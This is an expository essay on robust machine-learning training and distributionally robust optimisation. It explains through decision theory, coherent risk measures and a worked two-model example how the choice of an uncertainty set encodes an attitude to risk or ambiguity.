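# How the choice of uncertainty set in robust training encodes a risk attitude

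## Robust training, uncertainty sets and attitudes to risk

Robust training aims to produce a machine-learning model that performs well in bad circumstances as well as ordinary ones. In ordinary training, the developer looks for the model with the lowest average error. In robust training, the developer first defines a set of circumstances the model might meet, called the *uncertainty set*, such as slightly altered images or a different mix of users. The developer then looks for the model whose error is lowest in the worst of those circumstances. In worst-case evaluation, testers measure how a finished model performs against the worst member of such a set, without retraining it.

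Somebody has to choose the uncertainty set, because the mathematics does not determine it. A larger set usually protects against more dangers but worsens average performance, and dangers outside the set have no weight in the training objective. The choice therefore implies an attitude to risk, even if nobody intended it to.

### Average case and worst case

A loss function $\ell(\theta, z)$ is a score for how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on a case $z$; higher is worse. If cases come from a probability distribution $P$, ordinary training means solving

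$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\,[\ell(\theta, z)],$$

that is, finding the parameters with the lowest expected loss. Nobody has $P$ itself, so in practice developers average the loss over their training data. The simplest robust alternative drops the probabilities altogether:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{z \in \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(\theta, z).$$

The formula selects the candidate $\theta$ whose worst case in the set $\mathcal{Z}$ is least bad. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), notes that the result can be too conservative to use, because only the worst case matters, however improbable it is. Most current methods keep some of the probabilities and take the worst case over a narrower set.

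One option is to take it over perturbed inputs. Image classifiers can mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks against such changes by solving

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right],$$

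where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\delta$ a change to the image. The average over images stays, and the worst case enters separately for each image. Their set $\mathcal{S}$ holds every change that moves no pixel value by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon$, the *perturbation budget*. A photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle can differ by far more than $\varepsilon$ at many pixels, and the training gives no guarantee about it.

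Another option is to let the whole distribution shift. This is *distributionally robust optimisation*, or DRO:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\,[\ell(\theta, z)].$$

Here "sup" is the maximum, or the limit the values approach if no distribution reaches it. The set $\mathcal{U}$ often contains every distribution within some distance $\rho$, the *radius*, of a *nominal distribution*, which is usually that of the training data. (Kuhn and colleagues call a set of distributions an "ambiguity set"; this report uses "uncertainty set" for this too.) DRO covers the range between two extremes. At $\rho = 0$ the set has one member and the problem is ordinary training. If $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution over $\mathcal{Z}$, the worst one puts all its probability on the worst case, and the problem is the strict worst case of the earlier formula.

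The set can also consist of attackers with a budget. In a red-team exercise, where people try to make a model misbehave, the budget is the attempts, time, skill, access and computing power they have. Assumptions about the attacker's budget matter even for images. Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it strays outside $\mathcal{S}$. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better, and compared this limit to cryptographers' convention of considering only attackers with feasible amounts of computation. Access made a large difference on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, where their network classified 46% of images correctly against an attacker who could inspect it and more than 64% against attackers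 without direct access.

Both the size and the shape of the uncertainty set matter. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2008) illustrates this with an investor who divides money among cash and ten risky assets, using 300 months of past returns. The investor requires that the portfolio lose nothing for any returns in a chosen set. As a rough rule, a bigger set means a lower expected return and a smaller chance of loss. Bertsimas and colleagues solved the problem for three shapes of set at 200 sizes each, and compared the results with portfolios optimised on the exact historical distribution. On the original data, the exact method did slightly better, with a chance of loss at most about 2 to 3% lower. They then perturbed each return at random by up to 2%, and at least one of the robust methods beat the exact one at every return level they tried.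 The shape that performed best on the perturbed data had looked the most conservative on the original data.

### Two models and five conditions

Suppose a developer must choose between two trained models, A and B, for use in five equally common conditions, such as five hospitals that each send the same number of scans.

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Condition 5 | Mean loss | Worst loss |
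|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A is much better than B in four conditions and much worse in the fifth. A developer who minimises the average loss picks A, which averages 3 to B's 4, while one who minimises the strict worst case picks B, whose highest loss is 4 compared with A's 11.

An uncertainty set can also lie between these extremes. Let $q$ be the share of cases that come from condition 5. A's expected loss is $11q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 10q$ and B's is 4 for every $q$, so the two are equal at $q = 0.3$. If the set allows the share of condition 5 to rise from its nominal 20% to at most 25%, A's worst expected loss is 3.5 and the developer still picks A. If the set allows the share to rise to 40%, A's worst expected loss is 5 and the developer picks B.

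This example has no models between A and B, so every uncertainty set leads to one or the other, and a slight change in the limit near 30% reverses the choice. Real training usually has many candidate models between such extremes, so the result tends to change more gradually. But each set still leads to a particular balance between performance in the common conditions and in the rare bad one.

### Risk and ambiguity

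A developer might set that limit at 40%, when the condition's share in the data is 20%, because they doubt that the share will stay at 20%. Or they might be sure of the 20% and want insurance against a loss of 11. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but decision theorists distinguish the reasons. The first is a response to *ambiguity*, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. The second is a response to *risk*, which is uncertainty about outcomes whose probabilities are known. Economists often call ambiguity "uncertainty", or "Knightian uncertainty" after the economist Frank Knight.

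The standard illustration comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls. Another holds 100 red and blue balls in an undisclosed mix. You choose an urn and win 100 dollars if you correctly name the colour of a ball drawn from it at random. Many people prefer the urn with the known mix whether they bet on red or blue.

No single probability can explain both choices. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has a chance below one half in the unknown urn, and someone who prefers it when betting on blue must think the same of blue. But the ball is either red or blue, so the two chances must add up to one. This pattern is called *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known over unknown probabilities.

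Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain the choices by proposing that the bettor has too little information about the unknown urn to settle on one probability, so considers several and judges each bet by the lowest expected value among them. If the bettor thinks the urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, the lowest chance of winning is 40% for a bet on either red or blue, which is worse than the 50% at the other urn. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*, and it is the same as the rule in the DRO formula apart from the change of sign between utility and loss.

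A cruder rule that looks only at the worst outcome would not explain the choices, because the worst outcome of every bet is to win nothing, which makes the urns equally good. The bettor is instead cautious about which probabilities to use. Ellsberg says that people act as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggest, but do not expect the worst. A set that runs from 40 to 60 red balls has that effect. One that runs from 0 to 100 is far more pessimistic, though the two sets differ only in size. Whether it is reasonable to behave like this is disputed.

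### Origins

Worst-case reasoning of this kind developed in several fields at once. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, choosing the action whose greatest expected loss is smallest, and in his 1950 book recommended it for cases where the experimenter has no prior probabilities. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied the idea to a newsvendor who must order stock before learning the demand, and who knows the mean and variance of demand but not its distribution. Scarf worked out the order with the highest worst-case expected profit. If the profit on a copy sold is greater than the cost of a copy left over, that order is larger than the mean demand, so planning for the worst case does not always mean ordering cautiously. In 1973 Allen Soyster dropped probabilities and looked for decisions that do best against the worst parameter values in a set, which was the start of robust optimisation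 proper. According to Kuhn and colleagues, researchers neglected this work until the late 1990s. Researchers later came to see ambiguity sets based on means and variances as too loose, because very different distributions can share both, and in the 2010s they turned to sets with a radius around the observed data.

In their 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when that person follows the maxmin rule, ranking options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The axiom that introduces caution is about hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue from the unknown urn. Tossing a fair coin to choose the colour gives an even chance of winning whatever the mix, and the axiom requires that this person like the coin toss at least as much as either bet. If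 the person is not indifferent among all options, the preferences also determine the set uniquely, provided that it is closed and convex (it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members). So for someone who obeys the axioms, a different set of this kind means different preferences.

Machine learning researchers reached the same formula through work on security. In the mid-2010s, they trained image classifiers on deliberately misleading pictures, a practice known as *adversarial training*. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues recast it as a min-max problem and traced the formulation back to Wald.

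### Where caution enters

A developer who prefers B to A is being cautious, but the preference could reflect different kinds of caution. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, helps distinguish them because caution can enter through any of its three parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) identifies these parts as a utility function, which assigns values to outcomes, a probability function, and a rule that combines the two by taking the average.

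Caution can enter through the loss function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. A loss of 11 may be much more than eleven times as harmful as a loss of 1, because small errors waste a minute of a doctor's time and large ones injure patients. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the listed loss. A's average harm is then $(1+1+1+1+121)/5 = 25$, and B's is 16. The developer picks B by plain averaging, without considering the worst case. In orthodox expected utility theory, caution can enter only this way. This is also what economists usually mean by risk aversion. For example, a thousand dollars matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

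A developer can also accept the losses as they stand, and that condition 5 makes up exactly 20% of cases, yet give bad outcomes more weight than their frequency. This is an attitude to risk in a narrower sense, and it enters through the rule that combines the losses. If condition 5 counts double, with a weight of 40%, A's weighted loss is $0.4 \times 11 + 0.6 \times 1 = 5$ and the developer prefers B.

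It can also enter through the attitude to ambiguity, or uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Suppose the records are poor and the share of condition 5 might be anything from 10% to 40%, so that A's expected loss is between 2 and 5. A developer who uses a best estimate of 20% still picks A. One who follows the maxmin rule scores A at its worst expected loss, 5, and picks B. Better records might narrow the range and bring this developer back to A, but they would not change the choice of someone who already accepted the 20% and doubled its weight.

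In these last two cases A gets the same score, 5, for different reasons. The scores match because of a general result that each *coherent risk measure*, one of a large class of cautious scoring rules for known probabilities, is a worst-case average over some set of distributions. A developer can therefore choose the same uncertainty set either because they don't know the probabilities or because they dislike risk.

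## How to read the risk attitude off a given set

A developer can usually work out which attitude to risk an uncertainty set implies, because the worst expected loss over the set often equals a simpler score, such as the average loss in the worst tenth of cases. The theory linking sets to scores comes from finance, where banks and insurers need to know how much money to hold against possible losses. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a score for uncertain losses should have, and called a score with all four *coherent*.

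### The axioms and the theorem

Let $R(X)$ be the score of an uncertain loss $X$, with higher scores for worse prospects. Written for losses, the four axioms are:

- *Monotonicity*: if $X$ never exceeds $Y$, then $R(X) \le R(Y)$. A model that does at least as well in every condition cannot get a worse score.
- *Translation invariance*: $R(X + c) = R(X) + c$. Adding 2 to the loss in every condition adds 2 to the score.
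- *Positive homogeneity*: $R(kX) = kR(X)$ for any $k > 0$. Counting losses in cents instead of dollars does not change the ranking.
- *Subadditivity*: $R(X + Y) \le R(X) + R(Y)$. Two losses taken together score no worse than the sum of their separate scores.

Subadditive risk measures favor spreading risk. Take model A from the example, with a loss of 11 in condition 5 and 1 elsewhere, and its mirror image A′, with a loss of 11 in condition 1 and 1 elsewhere. If a coin toss decides which model handles each scan, the expected losses in the five conditions are 6, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The strict worst case is 11 for either model alone and 6 for the mixture. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include the same preference for hedging, as in the coin toss between red and blue.

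Some familiar scores fail the test. Value-at-risk, which banks have used widely, is a quantile that no uncertainty set produces. At the 75% level, it is the smallest loss that at least three quarters of cases do not exceed. It scores A and A′ at 1 each but the mixture at 6, so it penalises hedging. It would also score A at 1 even if the loss in condition 5 were a thousand.

Every worst-case expectation is coherent. If $X$ never exceeds $Y$, its expected value is no higher under any distribution in the set, so its worst expected value is no higher either. Adding a constant to a loss shifts every expectation by that constant, and multiplying it by a positive constant scales every expectation by the same factor, so the worst expectation changes in the same way. Subadditivity holds because the worst expected value of $X + Y$ uses one distribution for both losses. Taking each loss's worst distribution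 separately gives a total at least as large.

The converse is also true. Ang, Sun and Yao (2018), in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, give a version of the theorem for known nominal distributions $P$: a score $R$ is coherent, and satisfies a technical continuity condition, exactly when there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of distributions such that

$$R(X) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X].$$

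Each $Q$ in the set is a reweighting of $P$, so it makes some cases more common and others rarer, but adds no cases that have probability zero under $P$. The set for a given score $R$ contains every such $Q$ whose expected loss never exceeds the score, whatever the loss $X$. The worst case over this set therefore cannot exceed $R(X)$. It reaches $R(X)$ because the axioms make $R$ a convex function whose graph is a cone, so at each point of the graph a flat surface through the origin touches it and lies on or below it everywhere else. Such a surface is a weighted sum of the losses in the different cases. Monotonicity keeps the weights from being negative and translation invariance makes them add up to one, so they are probabilities.

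According to Ang and colleagues, a version of the theorem for finitely many cases existed long before anyone defined coherent risk measures. The theorem also identifies the set uniquely if it is closed and convex. A developer who lists four scenarios therefore has the same risk attitude as one who lists the four and every mixture of them. Enlarging a set can raise the scores but never lower them, and merging two sets gives each model the higher of its two scores.

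### A cap on reweighting

The easiest set to translate limits how much more common any case may become. Let $w(z)$ be the weight of case $z$, meaning the number of times more common it is under $Q$ than under $P$. The expected loss under $Q$ is then $\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$. For a fraction $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the set contains every reweighting with

$$0 \le w \le \frac{1}{\tau}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_P[w] = 1.$$

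With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, no case may become more than ten times as common as in the data.

An adversary who wants the average loss to be as high as possible gives the maximum weight, $1/\tau$, to the worst cases first. Once the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases has this weight, no probability is left, because $\tau \times 1/\tau = 1$, so all other cases get a weight of zero. The worst expected loss is therefore the average loss over the worst fraction $\tau$ of cases, which is the *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, at level $\tau$.

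The proof by Ang and colleagues makes this precise. For any number $\beta$ and any permitted weights,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell] = \beta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell - \beta)] \le \beta + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_P[\max(\ell - \beta, 0)].$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality drops the cases with losses below $\beta$, which can only lower the total, and gives the rest their maximum weight. If $\beta$ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction $\tau$, the two sides are equal under the adversary's weights, so CVaR is the minimum of the right-hand side over $\beta$. This formula is convenient for training because a developer can minimise over $\beta$ and the model's parameters together without searching for the worst distribution.

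For model A, condition 5 makes up the worst 20% of cases. When $\tau$ is at least 0.2, the worst fraction contains all of condition 5 and some of the others, and the average loss is $1 + 2/\tau$. When $\tau$ is smaller than 0.2, it is 11. (Many authors, including Ang and colleagues, label CVaR with $\alpha = 1 - \tau$, so their 95% level corresponds to $\tau = 0.05$.)

A developer who uses this set cares only about the tail. At $\tau = 0.1$, improving a model's best 90% of cases does not reduce the worst expected loss. A floor on the weights softens this attitude. If each case's weight must stay between half and twice its normal value, the worst expected loss is half the ordinary mean plus half the CVaR at $\tau = 1/3$. For A this is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 7 = 5$.

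### Chi-square balls

A cap limits each weight separately, while a *ball* limits the total distance from the nominal distribution. The chi-square distance is the average squared difference between the weights and 1, $\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]$, and the chi-square ball contains every reweighting for which this is at most $\rho$.

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the loss under $P$. For any distribution in the ball,

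$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \mu = \mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)(\ell-\mu)] \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2]} \; \sigma \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma.$$

The first inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two quantities by their typical sizes. The worst expected loss is therefore at most $\mu + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$. To reach this bound, the adversary must use the weights $w = 1 + \sqrt{\rho}\,(\ell - \mu)/\sigma$, which is possible only if none of them is negative. The bound is therefore exact when $\sqrt{\rho}\,(\mu - \ell_{\min}) \le \sigma$, where $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss, and too high otherwise.

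Suppose a model has a loss of 0 in one condition and 10 in the other four. Its mean loss is 8 and its standard deviation is 4. At $\rho = 1$ the formula gives 12, but no reweighting can raise the average above 10. Scoring models by mean plus one standard deviation would rank this model below one that loses 10 everywhere, which breaks monotonicity. The true worst case over the ball is 10 for both models. In this example the formula is exact only up to $\rho = 0.25$.

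Within the exact range, the developer dislikes variation both above and below the mean. A model with losses of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 17, where the 17 is a rare disaster, has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 4. So does a model with losses of 11, 11, 11, 11 and 1, where the 1 is a rare success. Both therefore score 10 at $\rho = 0.0625$, which someone who wants protection from rare disasters might not expect. Under CVaR at $\tau = 0.2$, the first model scores 17 and the second scores 11.

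Kuhn and colleagues prove that the mean plus $\sqrt{\rho}$ standard deviations is an upper bound at every radius. They also show that, for bounded losses and small radii, most smooth f-divergences (distances based on reweighting) lead to nearly the same score once put on a common scale, so the choice among them makes little difference to the risk attitude. The ball is also easier to compute with than the formula. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the worst case over a set of distributions is convex too, but minimising a mean plus a variance penalty directly can still be intractable.

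### Kullback–Leibler balls

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) distance is $\mathbb{E}_P[w \log w]$, with the natural logarithm. For any $\lambda > 0$, a classical inequality that Kuhn and colleagues credit to Donsker and Varadhan implies that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q, P) + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right].$$

If $Q$ is in a ball of radius $\rho$, the first term on the right is at most $\lambda\rho$. Choosing the $\lambda$ that gives the tightest bound yields the worst expected loss:

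$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \left\{ \lambda\rho + \lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] \right\}.$$

The logarithmic term is the *entropic risk measure*. It averages the exponential of the loss, so large losses dominate it. The adversary's weights are proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, so each extra $\lambda$ of loss multiplies a case's weight by about 2.7. A larger ball leads to a smaller $\lambda$, which makes the weights increase more steeply with loss.

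A KL ball encodes a strong aversion to extreme losses. If very large losses are too common, as with many power-law distributions, the average of $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ is infinite for every $\lambda$, and so is the worst expected loss, however small the ball. With a chi-square ball, the worst expected loss is finite as long as the loss has finite variance. When losses are bounded and the radius $\rho$ is small, the worst expected loss over a KL ball is close to the mean plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ standard deviations. Kuhn and colleagues note that this formula is exact for a linear loss and a normal distribution.

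The entropic risk measure with a fixed $\lambda$ is not coherent, because doubling every loss typically more than doubles the score. The worst case over a KL ball is coherent, because the best $\lambda$ doubles along with the losses. A developer who uses the exponential criterion with a fixed radius therefore has a slightly different risk attitude from one who fixes $\lambda$.

*Total variation* is another distance between distributions, equal to the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. If the adversary may only reweight observed cases, they take a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the cases with the lowest losses and put it on the worst case. The score is therefore $\rho$ times the worst loss plus $1-\rho$ times the CVaR at $\tau = 1 - \rho$. A developer who chooses this set gives the worst case a weight of at least $\rho$ in the score, even if its original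 probability was one in a million.

### Wasserstein balls and perturbations

A Wasserstein ball depends on which cases are similar to each other. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least cost of moving probability from one to the other, where cost is the amount of probability times the distance it travels. In its simplest form, known as the 1-Wasserstein distance, the worst expected loss satisfies

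$$\sup_{W_1(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] \le \mathbb{E}_P[\ell] + \rho\,L,$$

where $L$ is the steepest rate at which the loss changes with the input. Moving a case by one unit can raise its loss by at most $L$, and the average case can move by at most $\rho$. Kuhn and colleagues show that the two sides are equal if the loss is convex in the input and inputs can take any value. Otherwise the penalty can overstate the danger, because the steepest slope might be in a region that the adversary cannot reach or where the slope soon flattens out.

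The five losses in the table for A and B are not enough to calculate this score. Suppose that the conditions are levels of image brightness, one unit apart. A's loss stays at 1 up to condition 4 and then rises by 10 per unit, including beyond condition 5, while B's loss is 4 at every level. A's worst expected loss is then $3 + 10\rho$, so A and B tie at $\rho = 0.1$. At that value, the adversary can raise A's expected loss to 4 by moving 10% of all cases from condition 4 to condition 5, or by making the images in condition 5 half a unit more extreme than any in the data. If the conditions were five hospitals in no particular order, there would be no sensible distance to use.

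Training against a Wasserstein set mainly penalizes large changes in the loss from small changes in the input. A model with very uneven losses across the data can still score well if its loss changes gradually from one input to the next. The 1-Wasserstein penalty depends on the steepest slope of the loss anywhere, including where there is no data. Kuhn and colleagues show that for higher-order Wasserstein distances, which weight long moves more heavily, the penalty at small radii is an average of the slopes at the nominal cases, provided the loss is smooth enough.

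Adversarial training has a related structure, in which the adversary may change each image but not how common the images are. Ang and colleagues analyse a score of this kind for cases that fall into groups with fixed probabilities. The score takes the worst loss within each group and averages these across the groups. They prove that it can equal the ordinary mean even when losses vary, because it ignores differences between groups. Adversarial training therefore encodes extreme caution about changes to each image but none about some images being much harder than others.

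A's score depends heavily on the grouping. If conditions 1 to 4 form one group and condition 5 another, A scores $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 11 = 3$, the same as its mean. If conditions 1 and 2 form one group and conditions 3, 4 and 5 the other, it scores $0.4 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 11 = 7$.

### One attitude in three units

Under the cap, the chi-square ball or the KL ball, the choice between models A and B depends only on $q$, the largest probability the set allows for condition 5. A's other four losses are equal, so shifting probability among them doesn't change its expected loss. As before, the choice switches from A to B at $q = 0.3$, where A's expected loss of $1 + 10q$ reaches B's 4.

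To convert this share into a cap, divide it by the nominal share of 0.2. The weight of condition 5 may be at most 1.5, so $\tau = 1/1.5 = 2/3$. The chi-square distance is

$$0.2\left(\frac{0.3}{0.2} - 1\right)^2 + 0.8\left(\frac{0.7}{0.8} - 1\right)^2 = 0.0625.$$

The formula with the standard deviation agrees. A's losses have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, and $3 + 0.25 \times 4 = 4$, which is B's score. The KL distance is $0.3\log(0.3/0.2) + 0.7\log(0.7/0.8)$, or about 0.028. The same calculation for other shares gives this table:

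| Greatest share of condition 5 | CVaR level $\tau$ | Chi-square radius | KL radius | A's worst expected loss | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | A |
| 25% | 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 3.5 | A |
| 30% | 0.67 | 0.0625 | 0.028 | 4 | Tie |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.105 | 5 | B |
| 100% | 0.2 | 4 | 1.61 | 11 | B |

Each row describes one attitude towards A and B, written in three units. The numbers are easy to misread. Even a chi-square radius of 0.0625 lets condition 5, the bad one, become 50% more common. A developer who switched from chi-square to KL but kept the radius at 0.0625 would let condition 5 rise to about 35%, and would choose B instead of being indifferent. Some authors define the chi-square distance with a factor of one half, which halves every radius in the chi-square column.

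The conversion holds for this pair of models but can fail for others. Consider a third model, C, with losses of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5. With the three sets from the row where A and B tie, C's worst expected loss is 4.6 under the cap, 3.89 under the chi-square ball and 3.86 under the KL ball. C therefore ranks below B under the cap but above it under both balls. The rankings differ because the cap lets all three bad conditions become 1.5 times as common at once, raising their joint share from 60% to 90%, while the balls limit the total reweighting and allow a joint share of only about 72%. CVaR at $\tau = 2/3$ therefore penalises common, moderate failures more than either ball that treats A's rare, severe failure in the same way. To compare two sets, a developer should calculate the worst expected loss under each for several realistic models.

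### Starting from the attitude

A developer can also begin with a risk measure and construct the set from it. Bertsimas and Brown do this in *Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization* (2009) for problems whose outcome is a linear function of uncertain quantities, such as choosing a portfolio whose return is a weighted sum of asset returns. The decision-maker picks a coherent risk measure. That measure and the *support*, meaning the values the uncertain quantities can take, together determine an explicit uncertainty set.

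In the investment problem from the survey by Bertsimas and colleagues, one of the three sets has this form. Suppose the investor wants the portfolio's average return over its worst 30 of the 300 months to be at least zero, which is a limit on CVaR at $\tau = 0.1$. The corresponding set contains the assets' average returns over every possible selection of 30 months, and every mixture of these averages. A portfolio meets the CVaR limit exactly when it doesn't lose money under any returns in this set. At $\tau = 1$ the set shrinks to a single point, the average of all 300 months. At $\tau = 1/300$ it contains the returns from every observed month and every mixture of them.

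Bertsimas and Brown also study *distortion risk measures*, which weight losses by their rank, with more weight on the worse ones. They show that when the data consist of finitely many cases with rational probabilities, finitely many CVaR measures generate all distortion risk measures. In the example, a developer might give the worst of the five conditions a weight of 40% and each of the others 15%. This equals three quarters of the mean plus one quarter of the strict worst case, both of which are CVaRs. For A, the result is $0.75 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 11 = 5$. A developer may well find it easier to say how much the worst condition should count than to choose a KL radius, which few people have intuitions about.

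In the same year, Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim went in the opposite direction in *Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets*, deriving the risk measure from a set of values for the uncertain quantities. An ellipsoid around the average returns, for example, leads to a penalty on the portfolio's standard deviation. Ang and colleagues give a new proof of the paper's main theorem, which shows that the risk measure is coherent only if every point in the set is an average that some reweighting of the possible outcomes could produce. If an asset's price never falls, an ellipsoid around its average return may still include negative returns, and the asset then appears riskier than cash even though it never does worse. Bertsimas and Brown avoid this problem by using the support as well as the risk measure.

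### Where the translation stops

Reading a risk attitude off a set assumes that the set only reweights outcomes the nominal distribution already contains. Suppose a sixth hospital with a new type of scanner might join the five in the example, and that A would have a loss of 50 there and B a loss of 4. The nominal distribution gives this hospital a probability of zero, and a chi-square or KL ball of any radius leaves it at zero, so A's score never exceeds 11. If a different set lets the sixth hospital send up to 3% of the scans while the rest keep their proportions, A's worst expected loss is $0.97 \times 3 + 0.03 \times 50 = 4.41$ and the developer picks B. No degree of risk aversion under the nominal distribution would make the sixth hospital count, because an event with probability zero gets no weight. The set instead encodes a belief about what could happen. The developer could add the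 sixth hospital to the nominal distribution and then reweight as before, but would first have to give it a probability.

Wasserstein balls can include unseen events, as in the example of the brighter images. So can total variation balls, unless their definition excludes them. Kuhn and colleagues point out that total variation and similar distances measure how much probability leaves the observed cases but not where it goes, so the adversary moves it to the worst point that the developer has declared possible. The result can then depend more on that declaration than on the radius. For the KL distance, the order of the two distributions determines whether unseen events are allowed. $\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)$, the version used above, excludes them. $\mathrm{KL}(P,Q)$ allows them but requires $Q$ to keep some probability on everything that is possible under $P$.

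A set also shows only the caution that is not already in the loss function. Foellmer and Weber explain in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures* that Gilboa and Schmeidler's weaker axioms keep the utility function and replace the expectation with a coherent risk measure. Caution can therefore come from the utility function, the risk measure, or both. Suppose that the harm from a loss $\ell$ is $\ell^{1.2}$, so that harm grows slightly faster than the loss. A's harm in condition 5 is then about 17.8 and B's harm is about 5.3 everywhere. The choice now flips when the share of condition 5 reaches 25.5% instead of 30%, so the same set goes with a more cautious attitude.

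Even with a fixed loss function and no unseen events, the set does not show whether the developer dislikes risk or doubts the odds. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, gives both as reasons for using risk measures, and the entropic risk measure shows how completely the two can coincide. For a fixed $\lambda$,

$$\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\ell/\lambda}\right] = \sup_Q \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P) \right\}.$$

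The left-hand side describes someone who trusts $P$ and thinks that harm grows exponentially with the loss. The right-hand side describes someone who does not trust $P$ and considers every reweighting of it, discounting each in proportion to its distance from $P$. The two people rank all models the same way, preferring A when $\lambda$ is above about 9.6 and B when it is below. An observer therefore cannot tell them apart by their choices under a single nominal distribution, although some economic models have separate parameters for attitudes to risk and to ambiguity.

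## Separating what is unknown from how much caution is wanted

A developer who takes the worst case over a range of shares for condition 5 must decide how wide to make the range. They might make it wide because their records are poor or because they strongly want to avoid bad surprises. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) points out that the size of the set in maxmin expected utility reflects both how much ambiguity someone faces and how averse they are to it. This makes the set hard to check, because a colleague with better records has grounds to correct a mistaken view of the evidence but not a taste for caution, and cannot tell from the set alone which of the two made it wide.

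### The axioms behind the set

The theorem by Gilboa and Schmeidler is about preferences between *acts*, which are options whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. In the running example the acts are models and the states are conditions. A mixture of two acts uses each with a fixed probability, like the coin toss between A and A′. There are six axioms:

- *Weak order*: the person can compare any two acts, and the comparisons are transitive.
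- *Certainty independence*: if the person prefers $f$ to $g$, they still do after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an act that has the same result in every state.
- *Continuity*: if $f$ is better than $g$ and $g$ is better than $h$, some mixture of $f$ and $h$ is better than $g$ and another is worse.
- *Monotonicity*: an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.
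- *Uncertainty aversion*: if the person is indifferent between $f$ and $g$, they like any mixture of the two at least as much as either.
- *Non-degeneracy*: the person is not indifferent among all acts.

Someone satisfies these axioms exactly when there are a utility function $u$ that is not constant and a closed, convex set $C$ of distributions such that they weakly prefer $f$ to $g$ whenever

$$\min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(g)].$$

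Certainty independence weakens the usual independence axiom by allowing mixing only with acts whose result is certain, rather than with any act. In Ellsberg's example of an urn with unknown proportions, a person may be indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. Mixing each bet half and half with the bet on red leaves the first unchanged and turns the second into a coin toss between red and blue. The usual axiom requires indifference between the two mixtures, but an ambiguity-averse person prefers the coin toss. Certainty independence does not apply here, because the result of a bet on red depends on the urn.

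To isolate the role of uncertainty aversion, *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) considers someone who satisfies the other five axioms but is indifferent to hedging. This person's set $C$ contains a single distribution, so someone who knows nothing about the urn but does not mind this has the same set as someone who is sure of its contents. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set has more than one member only because the person dislikes ambiguity, so it reflects that dislike as well as what they know.

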